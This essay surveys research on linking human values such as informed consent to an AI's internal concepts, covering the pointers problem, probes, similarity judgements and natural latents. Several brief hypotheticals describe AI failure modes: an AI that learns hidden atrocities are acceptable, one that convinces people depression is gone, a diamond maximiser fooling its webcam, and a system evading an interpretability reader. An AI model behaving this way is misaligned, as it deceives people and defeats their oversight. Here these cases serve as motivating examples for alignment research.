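# Connecting Human Values to an AI's World Model: Finding Shared Concepts and Testing the Translation

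## Why human values and an AI's world model do not connect by themselves

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. People state what they want in words such as harm, consent and honesty, but an AI system that learns from data reasons with internal quantities that nobody chose or labelled. Before such a system can protect consent, someone has to work out which of those quantities, if any, stand for consent, and the answer has to stay right in situations the system's builders never saw.

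### World model, ontology, latent variable

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds a neural network that drives the motors. Between camera and motors, the network works out where the robot is on a simplified floor plan. That floor plan, with the robot on it, is a world model, the part of a system that represents how its environment is and how it changes. The model's ontology is the set of things, properties and categories it uses to describe the room, here perhaps walls, open floor, obstacles and a position. The position is a latent variable, meaning that the network has to infer it because no pixel records it directly.

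Suppose the owner cares about a vase because it was her grandmother's. The robot's model represents the vase only as an obstacle at that spot. The robot may steer around it for years, but no variable in its model distinguishes an heirloom from a shoebox. If the owner tells the robot to take special care of heirlooms, it cannot tell which objects the instruction applies to.

### Activations and directions

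A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 numbers at each layer for every piece of text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result, number by number, to the list it receives. After three layers, the list is h₃ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃, where h₀ encodes the input and each Δ is one layer's contribution.

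A single number often doesn't stand for a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes single neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers therefore treat the whole list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and look for directions along which a concept varies.

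In a network with only two numbers per layer, "danger" might vary along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying an activation's entries by the matching entries of the direction and adding the results gives a score for how far the activation lies along it. The activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and (1, 4) scores 3.8, so the second input registers as more dangerous. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a human label from activations, and it is often little more than a direction of this kind with a cut-off. Researchers can also use the same direction to change what the model does, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes work that does this by shifting the activation along it.

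A direction is a useful approximation of a concept in a network, but Barez and colleagues warn against expecting too much of it. Some concepts lie along curved shapes. A direction that makes a language model refuse more or fewer requests may not be the network's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Some of a network's concepts may also have no human name.

### The pointers problem

Why not just tell the system what to value? John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the standard account of what goes wrong. Wentworth models a person as a textbook decision-maker. The person's world model consists of variables X, linked by cause and effect, and the person picks the action a that maximises

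E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here u scores how good a state of affairs is, do(a) means that the person brings about a, and E averages over everything the person is unsure of. Most of the variables in X are latent, because people value things like trees, cars and other people, while their eyes detect something like photon counts.

The function u takes the true values of these variables, but the person has only estimates of them. Someone can want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily and never learn whether it is so. This difference matters when an AI learns from people's judgements. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank worlds with mass graves in the news low, but worlds in which the killing goes unreported look fine to them, so the AI learns that people prefer genocide to be hidden. Asking people to rank the AI's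 actions instead only helps if they can foresee the effects, and some actions won't fit their world model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's. Observing behaviour is also insufficient, because people's choices depend on their estimates, and the AI can't learn from those choices how people value things the choices don't affect.

So the AI should aim at the real state of things, but the things a person values are variables in that person's model and may not exist anywhere else. For example, if a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do. Wentworth asks more generally which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the model's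 mistakes. But if it keeps its own, better model, it may have no variable for the person's values to take as input, so it would also need the concepts those values refer to.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives an everyday example of a human concept that an AI's world model might lack. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, whereas many psychologists see a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might model all of those phenomena in detail and have no variable for depression. If people asked it to get rid of depression, it could plausibly do more good than they could, but it could also just convince them that depression is gone.

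Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Wentworth's essay, thought the question important but not that new, since de Blanc had already described the "ontological crisis" of a single agent whose own ontology changes. She mainly objected that the essay leaves out learning. She sees a person's world model as a starting point that can be revised, so u has to make sense under every hypothesis the person might come to hold. A believer in ghosts would then already have some disposition about what to do in a world without them. Demski had considered this reply. Someone whose entire morality rests on the ghosts of their ancestors might not trust their first reaction to learning that ghosts don't exist, and would want help thinking it through. Kosoy's point seems right for concepts that people can revise calmly, and weaker for concepts on which much else depends.

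Some human concepts are likely to have counterparts in an AI's world model. Trees grow all over the Earth, and examining one reveals something about others, so even a very different mind would benefit from noticing the pattern. The theory of natural latents starts from that observation.

### The diamond maximiser

An AI can go wrong even when its goal has none of the vagueness of human values. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, argues this using the example of a machine with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its success is measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others.

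AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts sensor data, such as images from a webcam. The designers can interpret these predictions because they know the webcam's format, but they know nothing about the program's internals. The program may contain an atomically detailed model of the world, but designers who want the agent to make diamonds wouldn't know the model's format or which parts of it represent diamonds. Rewarding the agent for webcam images of diamonds wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could hold pictures of diamonds up to the webcam.

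Suppose the machine can only consider hypotheses in one fixed format, which describes the universe as a collection of classical atoms, as physicists might have pictured it before nuclear physics. Each atom is a token with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The machine can then compute the amount of diamond in any universe it can consider by counting the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens.

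The machine then receives data from nuclear and quantum physics. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and keep using the concept. The machine cannot draw this conclusion because none of its permitted hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest permitted hypothesis that fits the data is that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The machine now acts to increase the expected amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains this computer. Arbital does not claim to know what that would look like from our universe.

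Arbital separates two difficulties. With an unknown representation, the designers know what diamond is but cannot find it in the machine's model. An unknown substrate means that they are wrong or ignorant about what diamond is made of. A learning system will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it overturns quantum theory, and the old definition may then fail to identify them. Keeping the goal tied to diamonds through such a change is a separate problem, and it can require judgement. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a definition written before neutrons were discovered could not have settled whether it counts.

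A commenter on the entry objects that the example is misleading because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which the commenter says everyone already agrees is a dead end for real values. A system that learned what a "programmer" is from its perceptions can presumably use the same mechanism to learn what a programmer is under a new physics. This is a good objection, and language models have made it stronger, since they learn the word "diamond" from text without anyone specifying a token. The objection is weaker against the problem of the unknown representation, because a learned concept is stored in activations, in a format nobody chose, and people still have to find it. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

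### Four questions that people run together

"The model understands harm" can mean at least four things:

1. Does the AI have the concept?
2. Can we find it?
3. Does the AI use it?
4. Does the AI care about it?

A yes to one of these does not bring a yes to the next.

An AI's world model may contain a human concept without giving people a way to find it. AIXI's best hypothesis, for example, may represent every diamond on Earth and still give its designers no way to count them. People may also find a similar concept instead of the one they want. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment very well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should give whatever this neuron tracks a new name, because it overlaps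 with human sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways that the word "sentiment" hides.

Finding a concept in a system also does not show that the system uses it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network whose internal state has two parts. The first contains the world model, but all later layers use only the second. A probe on the first part would find the world model, even though it has no effect on the network's behavior. Actual networks show milder versions of this. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four world models on PushT, a simulated pushing task. Linear probes recovered the true state about equally well from all four, with R² (the share of variation that the probe explains) between 0.89 and 0.90, but success rates on the task ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The success rates come from only three evaluation seeds, but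 the probe scores are far too similar to explain such a wide range.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a starker gap in *Interpretability without actionability*, but their result needs more careful interpretation. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but this subtracts a detection rate from a ranking score, which are different measures. They also found that a better program for parsing the answers raised the share of hazards flagged from 45.1% to 72.9%. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from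 real patient messages, so a probe that only told the two kinds of text apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%. Some gap may well remain after accounting for these problems, but its size is hard to guess.

Showing that a network uses a representation requires changing the representation and observing the output. When Radford's group fixed the sentiment neuron at different values, the network wrote positive or negative reviews depending on the value.

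That network used sentiment, but nothing suggests that it cared about sentiment. Its training rewarded predicting the next character, whether the review was positive or negative. A system cares about a concept, in the sense that matters here, only if its choices aim at that concept, beyond using it to make predictions. The diamond maximiser shows that a system can use a concept without caring about it. After the shift in physics, its best hypothesis simulates our universe, including real carbon, and the machine relies on that simulation to predict what its webcam will show, but none of that carbon counts towards its goal.

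### What an interface has to do

An interface is any procedure that translates between human concepts and an AI's internal representations. Hewitt and colleagues treat the whole problem as communication between humans and AI, which must go in both directions.

The reader is the outward half of the interface. It takes an internal state and returns a description in human terms, such as "this plan leaves a patient untreated" or "this message deceives its recipient". Sometimes no human term fits, and the reader should output that result. Demski similarly holds that any translation between ontologies should fail gracefully where no good translation exists, instead of supplying the least bad one.

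In the inward direction, the interface takes a human concept and picks out the representation that a goal, a limit or an instruction should refer to. This is the harder direction, because the system may then optimise against whatever the interface picked out. An approximate value function is almost never good enough under such optimisation, which Demski takes as the reason pointers have to be right.

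An interface is reliable if, under the conditions of use, it is accurate on cases nobody has checked. Accuracy here means agreement with the truth rather than with people's estimates, since a system can match those estimates by fooling people. Demski asks that the AI's estimate of a variable correlate robustly with its true value, as judged from within our own model of the world. The unchecked cases matter because people care about things they cannot inspect, such as the unreported mass graves. Builders can test an interface only on reference cases, which are situations whose correct description people have agreed on in advance. A good score on these cases is evidence about how accurate the interface is on the rest.

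The strength of that evidence depends on the conditions of use. In Basu and colleagues' data, 66% of the physician-written cases were hazardous, compared with 6% of the real messages. Suppose a reader catches 90% of hazards and correctly passes 90% of harmless cases in both settings. About 95% of its alarms would be correct on the written cases, but only about 36% on the real messages. That share could fall further if the AI changed or if a system had a reason to evade the reader.

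## Choosing the human concept and the reference cases

The first step is to turn a value into concepts definite enough that people can agree which situations they cover. "Respect patients' wishes" is too vague to look for in a model's activations. Informed consent is a better starting point, although the term covers several concepts.

### A worked example: informed consent

Medical ethics usually asks for five things. The doctor has disclosed the risks and alternatives, the patient has understood them, she is capable of deciding, nobody is forcing her, and she has agreed. Builders should label each part separately, because a single yes or no doesn't show why a case fails. They might begin with these cases:

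| Case | Consent? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| An alert adult hears the risks of a knee operation, repeats them back and agrees a week later | Yes | Clear positive |
| During that operation, the surgeon also removes a harmless mole without having asked | No | Clear negative |
| A patient signs a form in a language she cannot read | No | Near miss: agreement without understanding |
| A patient understands everything but agrees only because her employer would fire her otherwise | No | Near miss: agreement under pressure |
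| A paralysed patient answers questions about the risks by blinking, then blinks "yes" | Yes | Near miss: consent without a signature |
| A patient says she doesn't want to hear the risks and tells the doctor to go ahead | People differ | Whether a patient can waive disclosure |
| A patient asks her eldest son to hear the diagnosis and decide | People differ | Whether a relative can decide |

The near misses matter most because if every positive case had a signature and no negative case did, a detector that only checked for signatures would get a perfect score.

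An unconscious patient who needs surgery at once has not consented, so her case should be labeled "no" for consent, even though most people want the surgeon to operate. A builder who labels it "yes" because operating is right has confused the concept of consent with the decision that depends on it.

*Constituting What Counts* proposes that people specify the lasting things in a scene, such as patients and doctors, and that the machine infer the events and processes that involve them. Consent is a difficult case for this proposal because disclosure and coercion are events, and people care a great deal about which events count as disclosure or coercion.

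### Labels, matched pairs and similarity judgements

Labelled examples show roughly which cases a human word covers, but they cannot show which feature of those cases the label is based on. For example, a probe could have scored well on the patient cases that Basu and colleagues used just by recognising which texts a physician had written.

A matched pair avoids this by changing only the concept. For example, "her employer says she will lose her job if she refuses" becomes "her employer says she will keep her job if she refuses". The two versions share a writer, a topic and a length, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of the effect of those features. The difference still includes anything that changes along with the concept in every pair. If all the coerced patients stand to lose something, the difference mixes coercion with loss, and the builders need further pairs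 in which a patient loses her job for unrelated reasons. Some concepts are also hard to change on their own. For example, it is hard to remove a patient's capacity to decide without also removing her understanding.

People can judge similarity without labels. They see three items and pick the odd one out, which shows that they find the other two most alike. Many such answers show how a whole set of concepts is related, which is more than a list of labelled cases can show. But if similarity is measured by the dot product of two activations, the answers can't single out one direction as "coercion", because rotating the whole space leaves every similarity unchanged.

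The answers also depend on what people attend to. Suppose people have to pick the odd one out of three patients: one who signs a form she can't read, one who reads it and signs freely, and one who reads it and signs under threat. Someone thinking about consent will pick the second, while someone thinking about reading will pick the first. A builder who wants judgements about consent has to ask for them, and then also provide labels.

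### Do concepts have to come before values?

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) argues that an observer cannot infer a person's values from her choices without knowing what options she thought she had. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked. She buys her coffee at the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows about the route through the building concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

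The formal setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's reward function R, a score for outcomes, from a record ζ of what she did:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

The standard method computes P(ζ | R) on the assumption that she plans with the true dynamics T, the rules for what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues replace T with a construal T̃, the simplified version of those rules that she actually plans with, and infer both unknowns together:

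P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is in plain view and she goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that 90% of the time, people pick their favourite among the places they think they can reach. If an observer assumes Alice has full knowledge, a bakery lover would make these choices with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and a restaurant lover with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. Starting from even odds, the observer would be 90% sure that she prefers the restaurant.

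An observer who allows for ignorance has two more hypotheses. A bakery lover who doesn't know about the building sees only one option on the last two trips, so she produces the record with probability 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9, compared with 0.1 for an equally ignorant restaurant lover. With equal odds on all four hypotheses, the probability that Alice prefers the bakery is now about 83%. Only the first trip distinguishes the two ignorant Alices. Without it, they would behave identically, and reasoning about construals could not tell them apart. Builders therefore need cases in which the person plainly sees all her options.

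Rane and colleagues also bound how much worse a policy learned without construals can perform on the true task:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards, R_max is the largest reward, and the last factor is the biggest mismatch between the real and the imagined result of any action, from 0 to 2. The bound rises steeply as γ approaches 1, but a high value doesn't show that a gap exists, because the bound is only an upper limit. It can also be very loose. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and a passage that Alice mistakes for a wall, the bound is 180, although total discounted reward in such a task cannot differ by more than 20.

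The better evidence is a simulation on small grid mazes, with shortcuts in place of the unlocked buildings. In the hard scenario, the simulated person preferred the pink goal, didn't notice the shortcuts, and reached that goal in one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for the other goal, while the joint method inferred the true preference. Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard scenario, 70% inferred the true preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three scenarios. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

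This shows that ignoring a person's concepts can lead to the wrong values. It doesn't quite show that concepts have to come first, since the successful method learned concepts and values together, and the researchers had specified in advance which feature of the maze people might overlook. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, make the stronger claim that, for AI in general, concepts must be aligned before anyone attempts to align values. People seem to need less than this, since *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can sometimes coordinate without conceptual agreement.

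*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a different objection, this one to inverse reinforcement learning itself. A reward function reduces values to a single number and loses the hierarchy among them. In the consent case, a patient may value privacy for its own sake or only because she fears for her job, and one score for "privacy kept" would not distinguish these two reasons.

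### Human-like similarities and learning what people value

If an AI groups situations as people do, feedback on one situation should carry over to others that people consider similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay a taxi after the ride. Between them, 200 people rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and difficulty, with 20 people rating each quality.

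The learner was a simple program that received a fixed table of similarities and could not alter it. It predicted the scores of new actions by

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the scores it has learned, K the similarities among the actions it has tried, and K* the similarities between those and the new ones. In effect, an action inherits the scores of the actions that the table puts near it. At each of 1,000 steps the program chose from ten actions and received a noisy version of the human score. It learned on 25 of the actions, and Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

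The tables came from 20 language models. Their rank correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, where 1 would mean the same ordering of all pairs. GPT-4 had the highest. Programs with more human-like tables scored higher on unseen actions for nine of the ten qualities, with correlations between human-likeness and score ranging from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. For the tenth, difficulty, human-like tables gave no significant benefit. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people's ratings of difficulty reflect their own abilities more than a shared idea of difficulty.

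With the human table, the program took about 18 actions rated below 50 for morality in the 1,000 test steps. With a control table based on the number of characters in each description, it took about 438. For morality, similarities between tried and untried actions predicted success better (0.77) than similarities among the tried actions alone (0.50). This suggests checking how people relate the reference cases to the cases the system will handle in use, as well as to one another.

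Better language models may have more human-like tables and also be better in other ways, so a correlation across models doesn't establish that the tables improve performance. Wynn and colleagues therefore shifted each model's table gradually towards the human one, and performance improved for all the models. The evidence that human-like tables make learning safer is weaker. For four qualities, including morality, programs with more human-like tables took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues report that these actions were mostly borderline and that severely bad actions became rarer.

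People may also already have wrongness in mind when they compare theft with not paying for a taxi, in which case the table contains part of the answer. When nine chat models played a text version of the game, the correlation with mean score fell to 0.1, partly because most of them almost never chose a bad action.

### Reshaping vision models with odd-one-out judgements

Wynn and colleagues gave a finished similarity table to a small program, but changing how a large network groups things takes far more judgements than people can supply. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) describes a way to extend the human data for image models. Such models often distinguish dog breeds well but miss broader groupings. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example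 of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

The human data consisted of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects. Large models trained directly on so few images overfit and forget earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore proceeded in three steps:

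1. They froze a large pretrained model and learned only a transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, so that similarities between the transformed images matched people's answers. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, which preserved the fine distinctions that the model already made. The target was a probability for each of the three possible answers, so that close calls stayed close.
2. They sorted about a million other images into 500 clusters with this "teacher" and drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied the answers.
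3. They trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's answers.

The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets from the original data, close to the 66.7% that the researchers estimate to be possible given how much people disagree. The researchers also tested the students on a new set of human judgements. On triplets from broadly different categories, where guessing gives 33%, the original models matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. Individual people matched the majority of the other participants 62% of the time, less often than the retrained models matched the majority answer. The preprint of the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) explains how the human figure was calculated and gives the number of participants as 473.

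The students also became better at ordinary vision tasks. Given one labelled example per class, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better under a form of distribution shift in which the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So human similarity judgements carried information about the world that these models had lacked.

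For concepts like consent, the result is encouraging but indirect. A photograph of a patient signing a form looks the same whether or not someone threatened her. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore the context of a judgement and relations more complex than similarity between pairs. They think language models probably have a similar weakness, but they tested the remedy only on vision models. Most of the training answers came from the teacher, so the students also learned its mistakes about people.

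### When people mean different things

An average can hide disagreement that builders need to know about. If ten people rate an action 0 and ten rate it 100, the mean is 50, the same as if all twenty had rated it 50. The probabilities in the vision study keep more information, but a 60/40 split could still mean either that everyone is unsure or that two groups are each quite sure of opposite answers.

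Asking the same people twice helps to distinguish these. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, and repeated every question. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. The figures for agreement between people need caution, because two people who answer a two-way question at random agree half the time, and average agreement across a large group can hardly fall below that. The 33% must therefore come from a stricter measure than simple agreement.

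A statistical model that grouped people by their answers, while allowing for their inconsistency, provides better evidence. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. Some of these may be differences in what people find relevant to similarity rather than in what they mean by "finch", but the effect is much the same for a builder who collects similarity data. People also overestimated how many others would answer as they did, so a builder's feeling that a case is clear is poor evidence that it is.

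*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* separates two sources of such disagreement. People may share a criterion but differ in how readily they apply it, or they may use different criteria. For most of the eight everyday categories studied, participants fell into subgroups with different criteria. A scale or range suits differences in how readily people apply a shared criterion, but different criteria require two concepts, because a midpoint between them may be a concept that nobody holds.

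*Naming in a multilingual context* reports how people in India named pictures in Kannada. On average, about 91% of responses to a picture fitted the intended concept, but only 71% of people used the most common correct name. The researchers dropped six pictures, including a tumble dryer and a burglar alarm, because nobody named the intended concept. Cases that work in one country may therefore fail in another, and a different word doesn't always mean a different concept.

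For each disputed case, builders should record every individual answer, whether people repeat it later, their reasons, the exact question, and who was asked, where and in which language. Suppose 22 of 40 people say the patient who refused to hear the risks has consented, 18 say she hasn't, and nearly all of them repeat their answer a month later. The first group says a patient may choose not to know, and the second says nobody can accept a risk she hasn't heard. The builders then have two concepts, consent with and without a right to waive disclosure, and should collect clear cases for each. The reader can report on both. People with the authority to do so should decide which concept a hospital's system acts on, and the builders should record who decided and why. If nearly everyone agrees on a case but is mistaken, builders need other methods to find the error, because records of disagreement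 won't reveal it.

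## Judging whether a shared concept can exist

Once builders have split consent into parts and agreed on the cases for each, they could look for those parts in an AI's activations. But if a probe fails, they won't know whether they built it badly or there was nothing to find, so it helps to judge beforehand which human concepts another mind is likely to have, and why.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

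An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps to predict the rest of the world. For example, an astronomer predicting a planet's motion can treat its sun as a single point with a mass. This summary omits almost everything about the sun, but it also works for comets and other planets. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, some summaries are useful for so many predictions that most minds learning from the same world will come to use them.

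The hypothesis allows for differences in experience. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects them to recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they see it. In a weaker version of the hypothesis, the world allows several good sets of abstractions, but few enough that an AI with many concepts will probably have the human ones.

People share some concepts more widely than others. *Convergence of abstractions* contrasts "cat" and "pain", which nearly everyone shares, with the border between blue and green and with what "freedom" means in a particular case. If the environment largely determines which concepts a mind forms, an AI is more likely to have the concepts people use to state their values.

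There is already evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks also contain much structure that people can interpret, and separately trained networks seem to develop similar representations. This evidence doesn't guarantee that any particular concept is shared, or that a system nobody has built yet will share our concepts. Wentworth and Lorell wanted conditions that guarantee translation between two minds is possible.

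### When translation is guaranteed

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) uses a small data set that also works well as an example here. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A person and an AI see two words, X₁ and X₂, but neither sees the topic.

The person explains the words with a latent variable L, the topic. The AI explains them with a latent M of its own, which might be a long list of numbers. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the person can be certain that L is a function of M, so that anyone who knew M could work out L. They assume that the two agents divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them:

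P_person(X₁, X₂) = P_AI(X₁, X₂)

They also assume that each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. This condition is called mediation. For L it is

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

and the same has to hold for M. In the example, a first word "cat" rules out "hammer" as the second word, so the words are connected. But for someone who already knows that the topic is animals, the first word gives no further help in guessing the second. Each of the four possible pairs has probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

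The person's latent has to meet one more condition, redundancy, which means that each observation is enough to determine it:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Either word alone reveals the topic, so the topic satisfies this too. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

If L is a natural latent, it is a function of M whatever M is. Given any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent because M mediates, so the topics computed from the two words are independent too. If each topic is "animals" with probability p, the two differ with probability 2p(1 − p). But the AI makes the same predictions as the person, so the two words never indicate different topics in its model either. Then 2p(1 − p) = 0, so p is either 0 or 1. Each value of M therefore determines the topic.

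Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. The AI could use the first word, X₁, as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. If L has to be a function of every latent the AI could use, it has to be a function of X₁. The AI could also use X₂, so L must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

A commenter on *Natural Latents* notes that this argument has to assume mediation for the person's latent and cannot derive it. For example, a constant such as the number 7 is a function of any latent but explains nothing about the words.

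If M is also a natural latent, L and M are functions of each other, so they carry the same information. The person and the AI may store that information quite differently.

### A coin, a gas and a die

Few real cases are as tidy as the two topics, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to approximate conditions. They measure the error in redundancy by the conditional entropy H(L | X), the average uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains for someone who knows only the observation X. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The error in mediation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, also in bits, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from those that the mediation formula would give. With two observations, if mediation holds to within ε_med and redundancy to within ε_red, then

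H(L | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Their worked example has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. The majority side is nearly redundant, because both batches will almost always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

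A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within roughly 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up about 6% of the possibilities. In those cases the second batch gives little information about which side won the first, so nearly 1 bit of uncertainty remains. In the other cases almost none remains. The average should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the winner of the first batch by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound can be lowered to 0.058 bits because the first batch determines its own winner exactly, though Wentworth and Lorell leave the proof to the reader.

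The winning side can be translated in this example, but it is not a natural latent because it fails mediation. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, about 900 of the next 1,000 will be too, and knowing only that heads won doesn't explain that. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winning side accounts for less than 1 of them.

The bias would be a better candidate, but no number of flips determines it exactly, so Carol would have to round it. If she rounds coarsely, the two batches nearly always give the same value, but that value doesn't fully explain the correlation between them. Finer rounding explains almost all of the correlation, but the two batches then often give different values.

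Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work avoided rounding by using stochastic natural latents, but its guarantees were weaker. Stochastic natural latents meet a weaker form of redundancy, in which each observation alone gives the same estimate of the latent as both together, even if the estimate is uncertain. The 2025 paper requires deterministic latents, which each observation determines on its own. When Wentworth and Lorell published it, they thought they had proved that an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with an approximate deterministic one. They have since added to the online version of *Natural Latents* that the proof has a fatal flaw and the problem is still open. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof, but showing that a concept is approximately a stochastic natural latent isn't yet enough to conclude that the stronger guarantee applies.

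Temperature is the standard physical example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant across regions. It also mediates between distant regions, because molecular motion is chaotic and, once the temperature is known, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about those of another. An AI that had never encountered the concept of temperature would still have to represent it in some form to explain why distant regions of a gas resemble one another. If the container is heated at one end, the temperature is no longer redundant, because no single region reveals the temperature of the rest.

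*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the idea to a neural network's internals. In its example, a person explains a series of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, and a network predicts them equally well using a complicated set of internal variables. If a researcher finds activations that account for the whole connection between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the die's bias, at least approximately, and may encode other things too. If she instead finds activations that she can estimate from either hundred alone, the bias must determine them, but they might encode only part of it, such as how often the die shows a one or a two. Activations with both properties carry the same information as the bias.

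### Testing the assumptions

The theorem requires the person and the AI to agree on predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about everything else. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* worries that AIs can learn from variables that people learn little from, and the reply is that the theorem allows this. Requiring agreement about X₁ and X₂ is still a serious restriction for systems that predict better than people do. For example, an AI might be able to tell from a patient's voice that she will be ill within a year, while her doctors see no connection. The theorem then doesn't apply to the voice and the illness, even though the doctors would want to know what the AI had noticed.

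The agents also have to divide their observations in the same way, because whether a natural latent exists can depend on the division. Suppose someone divides an ideal gas into the positions of all its molecules and their velocities, instead of into regions. Temperature can be inferred from the velocities, but the positions carry no information about it, so it is no longer redundant. Builders of an AI that reads text or receives camera images know the format of its input and can propose a division, but they still have to choose one that suits the concept.

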